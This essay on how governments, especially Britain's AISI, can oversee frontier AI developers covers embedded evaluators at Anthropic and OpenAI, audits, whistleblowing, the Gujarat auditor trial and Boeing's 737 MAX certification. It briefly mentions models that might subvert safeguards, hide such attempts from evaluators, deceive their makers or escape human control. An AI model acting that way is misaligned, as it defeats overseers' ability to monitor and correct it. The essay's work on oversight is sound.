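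Investigating an incident also takes more time than outsiders usually get. After the Hugging Face attack, three researchers spent six days on site examining OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis often lacked key details or was wrong.

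**Whistleblower channels** can reveal what a company left out of its documents, but employees who use them risk retaliation. AIWI, which advises AI workers on raising concerns, cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under American federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't prove that reporting internally is riskier than going to an outsider, because internal whistleblowers may also make up over 90% of all whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers. AISI could listen to such an employee in San Francisco, but it couldn't protect her job or demand the records that would confirm her story.

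**External audits** compare a company's controls with a standard. The White House accord relies on them, but there are few agreed standards for auditing frontier developers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor would therefore give a judgement that outsiders could not examine. She would rather companies published the evidence.

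Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. At OpenAI, Apollo is now assessing the claim that models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. An evaluator could falsify this with a single good counterexample. Verifying it is much harder, since a model that successfully hid its attempts would leave the same clean record as one that made none.

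### The embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work at a developer with access similar to an employee's. They could combine most of the checks above and follow a model through its development. Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 that their companies would admit such evaluators.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

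Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms METR obtained, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

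OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's access as "scoped". The table compares the two arrangements with the clearest published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
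| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

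METR has better terms than Anthropic's other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, although Anthropic said it would consider expanding the group's rights later.

Apollo Research may speak freely only with OpenAI employees the company has approved, and it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objecting that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages either. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

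Apollo Research also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but a true warning might never reach the public. Apollo Research is at least allowed to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so a refusal would be some evidence.

The assessors have different purposes. METR is to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its work looks like contract work. He welcomes the programme and thinks it plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the accord, but not Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems right, because the assessors need OpenAI's approval for each staff member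 they talk to, and few employees face that restriction.

METR's reports of 5 November came from an assessment that Anthropic had arranged before the embedding pledge, but they show what high access can achieve. METR used staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data to estimate that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

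This argument is reasonable, because an audit that revealed to every rival how to accelerate might do more harm than good. But the redactions leave AISI relying on METR's judgement. Anthropic would reduce this reliance by letting a small group of officials read the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality rules.

None of the terms in the grid requires a developer to delay a model because of what an evaluator finds. Apollo Research itself warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay about three and a half weeks after METR's reports, but the timing alone is weak evidence that METR influenced it.

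### Testers who need permission

Companies choose their evaluators and can stop inviting them, so a non-profit that publishes a harsh report may lose the access it needs for its next one. METR takes donations but no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they give it free access to their models. Not taking payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its need for strong working relationships with companies affected how it designed the project. For example, it offered them a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without publicity.

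METR deserves credit for its frankness about this, and its November reports were unflattering to Anthropic in the month the company listed on the stock market. But even an honest evaluator can be misled. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, it had to assume that the company gave many of its answers in good faith, and it said its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

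The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from a different experiment in Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required heavily polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the regulator to change this for about half of a sample of 473 factories over two years.

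For the factories in the reformed group, they made four changes:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not pick a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund at a fixed rate.
3. They sent other technical staff to repeat some of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

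Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Back-checks put the true share at 59%, so more than half of the clean reports were false. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. The factories responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones.

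The factories in the reformed group got all the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. The regulator could also close factories or cut off their water and electricity, so owners had reason to fear a more truthful report. Honest audits of AI developers might lead to less improvement if they are sent to an institute with no powers.

The reforms would also be hard to copy in AI for practical reasons. A second person can check a smoke reading by measuring again, but two good researchers may disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its makers. Only a few organisations have the skills to evaluate models, so there would be few evaluators to assign at random. Developers could still pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign evaluators to them. AISI could repeat a sample of the evaluators' tests on the same models. The developers would have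 to agree to all of this, and one that expected a bad result would have good reason to refuse.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Legal powers do not guarantee that a regulator knows enough to use them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft or refuse to certify it, but for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing selected and paid the employees who did this for its 737 MAX. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to them.

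The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down if a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the model only after China and the European Union had done so.

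In 2020, a House of Representatives committee published the conclusions of its investigation. It cited a survey of Boeing employees who did certification work, in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA office that oversaw these employees had roughly 45 staff, while Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

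The FAA could impose severe sanctions, and Boeing eventually paid heavily, but the crashes still happened. The agency had come to depend on the company for knowledge of the aircraft, which made it less likely to discover problems when it mattered. It also could not easily take back the work it had delegated to Boeing. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing so would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

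The FAA's mistake was letting Boeing control what the agency learned about a critical change, more than delegating work to the company at all. American air travel became extremely safe while the FAA was delegating, Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, and an agency that repeated all their work would be slow and expensive. AISI's technical staff can test models themselves, an advantage worth keeping if Parliament ever gives it legal powers. A British regulator that could ban models but learned about them only from developers' own evaluators would be in much the same position as the FAA.

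### Proposals that restore some power

Supervisors with information rights could examine a developer without waiting to be invited. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that officials should have the power to gather information from developers and wide discretion in using it. American bank supervision works partly this way. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest banking groups. There are few enough frontier developers for a government to do the same. A supervisor could ask for test results that a company had not disclosed, or question an engineer who had objected to a launch.

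The main objection to supervision is regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee. Supervisors spend years with the same people and may hope to work for them later at a much higher salary. Their discretion makes this worse, since nobody can easily tell a sensible concession from a favour. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* accepts that discretion is risky, and supports supervision only where it could achieve an aim that nothing else would, and where that aim is important enough to justify the risk. Rotating staff would limit capture, but some of their knowledge of each company would be lost.

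**Licensed private auditors** would give developers a legal protection they could lose. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers that opt in. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over its customers' misuse of its models.

Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of a £5 billion claim for misuse. A certificate that protects it from that claim is worth £50 million a year. If an auditor would withdraw the certificate on discovering a breach, the chance of discovery is 50% and the discount factor is 0.9, the threat of losing it would deter a breach worth up to £225 million to the developer. If courts so rarely held developers liable that the chance of the claim were 0.01%, the same threat would deter only a breach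 worth up to £2.25 million. The scheme therefore depends on developers facing a real risk of liability without the certificate.

The most serious objection is that developers would choose the most lenient auditor. Ball wants private certifiers to compete under government oversight, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Official approval did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat, where the regulator had licensed those who wrote the false reports. Assigning auditors at random would help, but it would remove much of the competition that Ball values. The scheme would also leave some victims of misuse unable to sue developers, so it should require developers to take considerably more care than they would have taken anyway.

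**Purchasing conditions** would restore some ability to exit, because a government could refuse to buy any model that an approved tester had not examined. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set testing requirements for uses such as critical infrastructure, and that Britain's accreditation service certify the firms able to meet them. Their main aim is to build a British testing industry, but the same requirements could keep an uncooperative developer out of public contracts.

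British public contracts are probably too small to outweigh the gains from a major launch. If they brought a developer £30 million of profit a year, even the certainty of losing them for three years would not deter a breach worth £100 million. Dropping a supplier also becomes harder over time. A health service that had built its records system around one company's model could not credibly threaten to drop it, because doing so would put patients at risk. Contract conditions of this kind work best if the government sets them before it buys and keeps a second supplier.

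Governments could improve what they ask developers to promise by using the test for foreign-investment agreements, which requires them to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks, holds its agreements to this test. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin applied it to the White House accord.

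A developer can promise to give AISI access to each new model before release, or to delay a release after a bad test, but AISI cannot enforce either promise. The first does fairly well on effectiveness and verification, since early testing is useful and AISI knows whether it has received access. The second would be effective if the developer kept it, and AISI could verify this if both sides had agreed beforehand what counts as a bad result.

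The test describes a good agreement but gives no one the power to obtain one. Companies accept the American committee's terms because they want a deal approved, and the president can block it. AISI has no approval to withhold, but British ministers sometimes do. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can block certain acquisitions or attach binding conditions to them, and AI is one of the sectors in which buyers must notify the government. If a frontier developer wanted to buy a British AI company, ministers could try to make early access to the developer's models a condition of the sale, if they could connect that condition to a security risk arising from the purchase. Such opportunities would be irregular, and a developer with no plans to buy anything in Britain would be unaffected.
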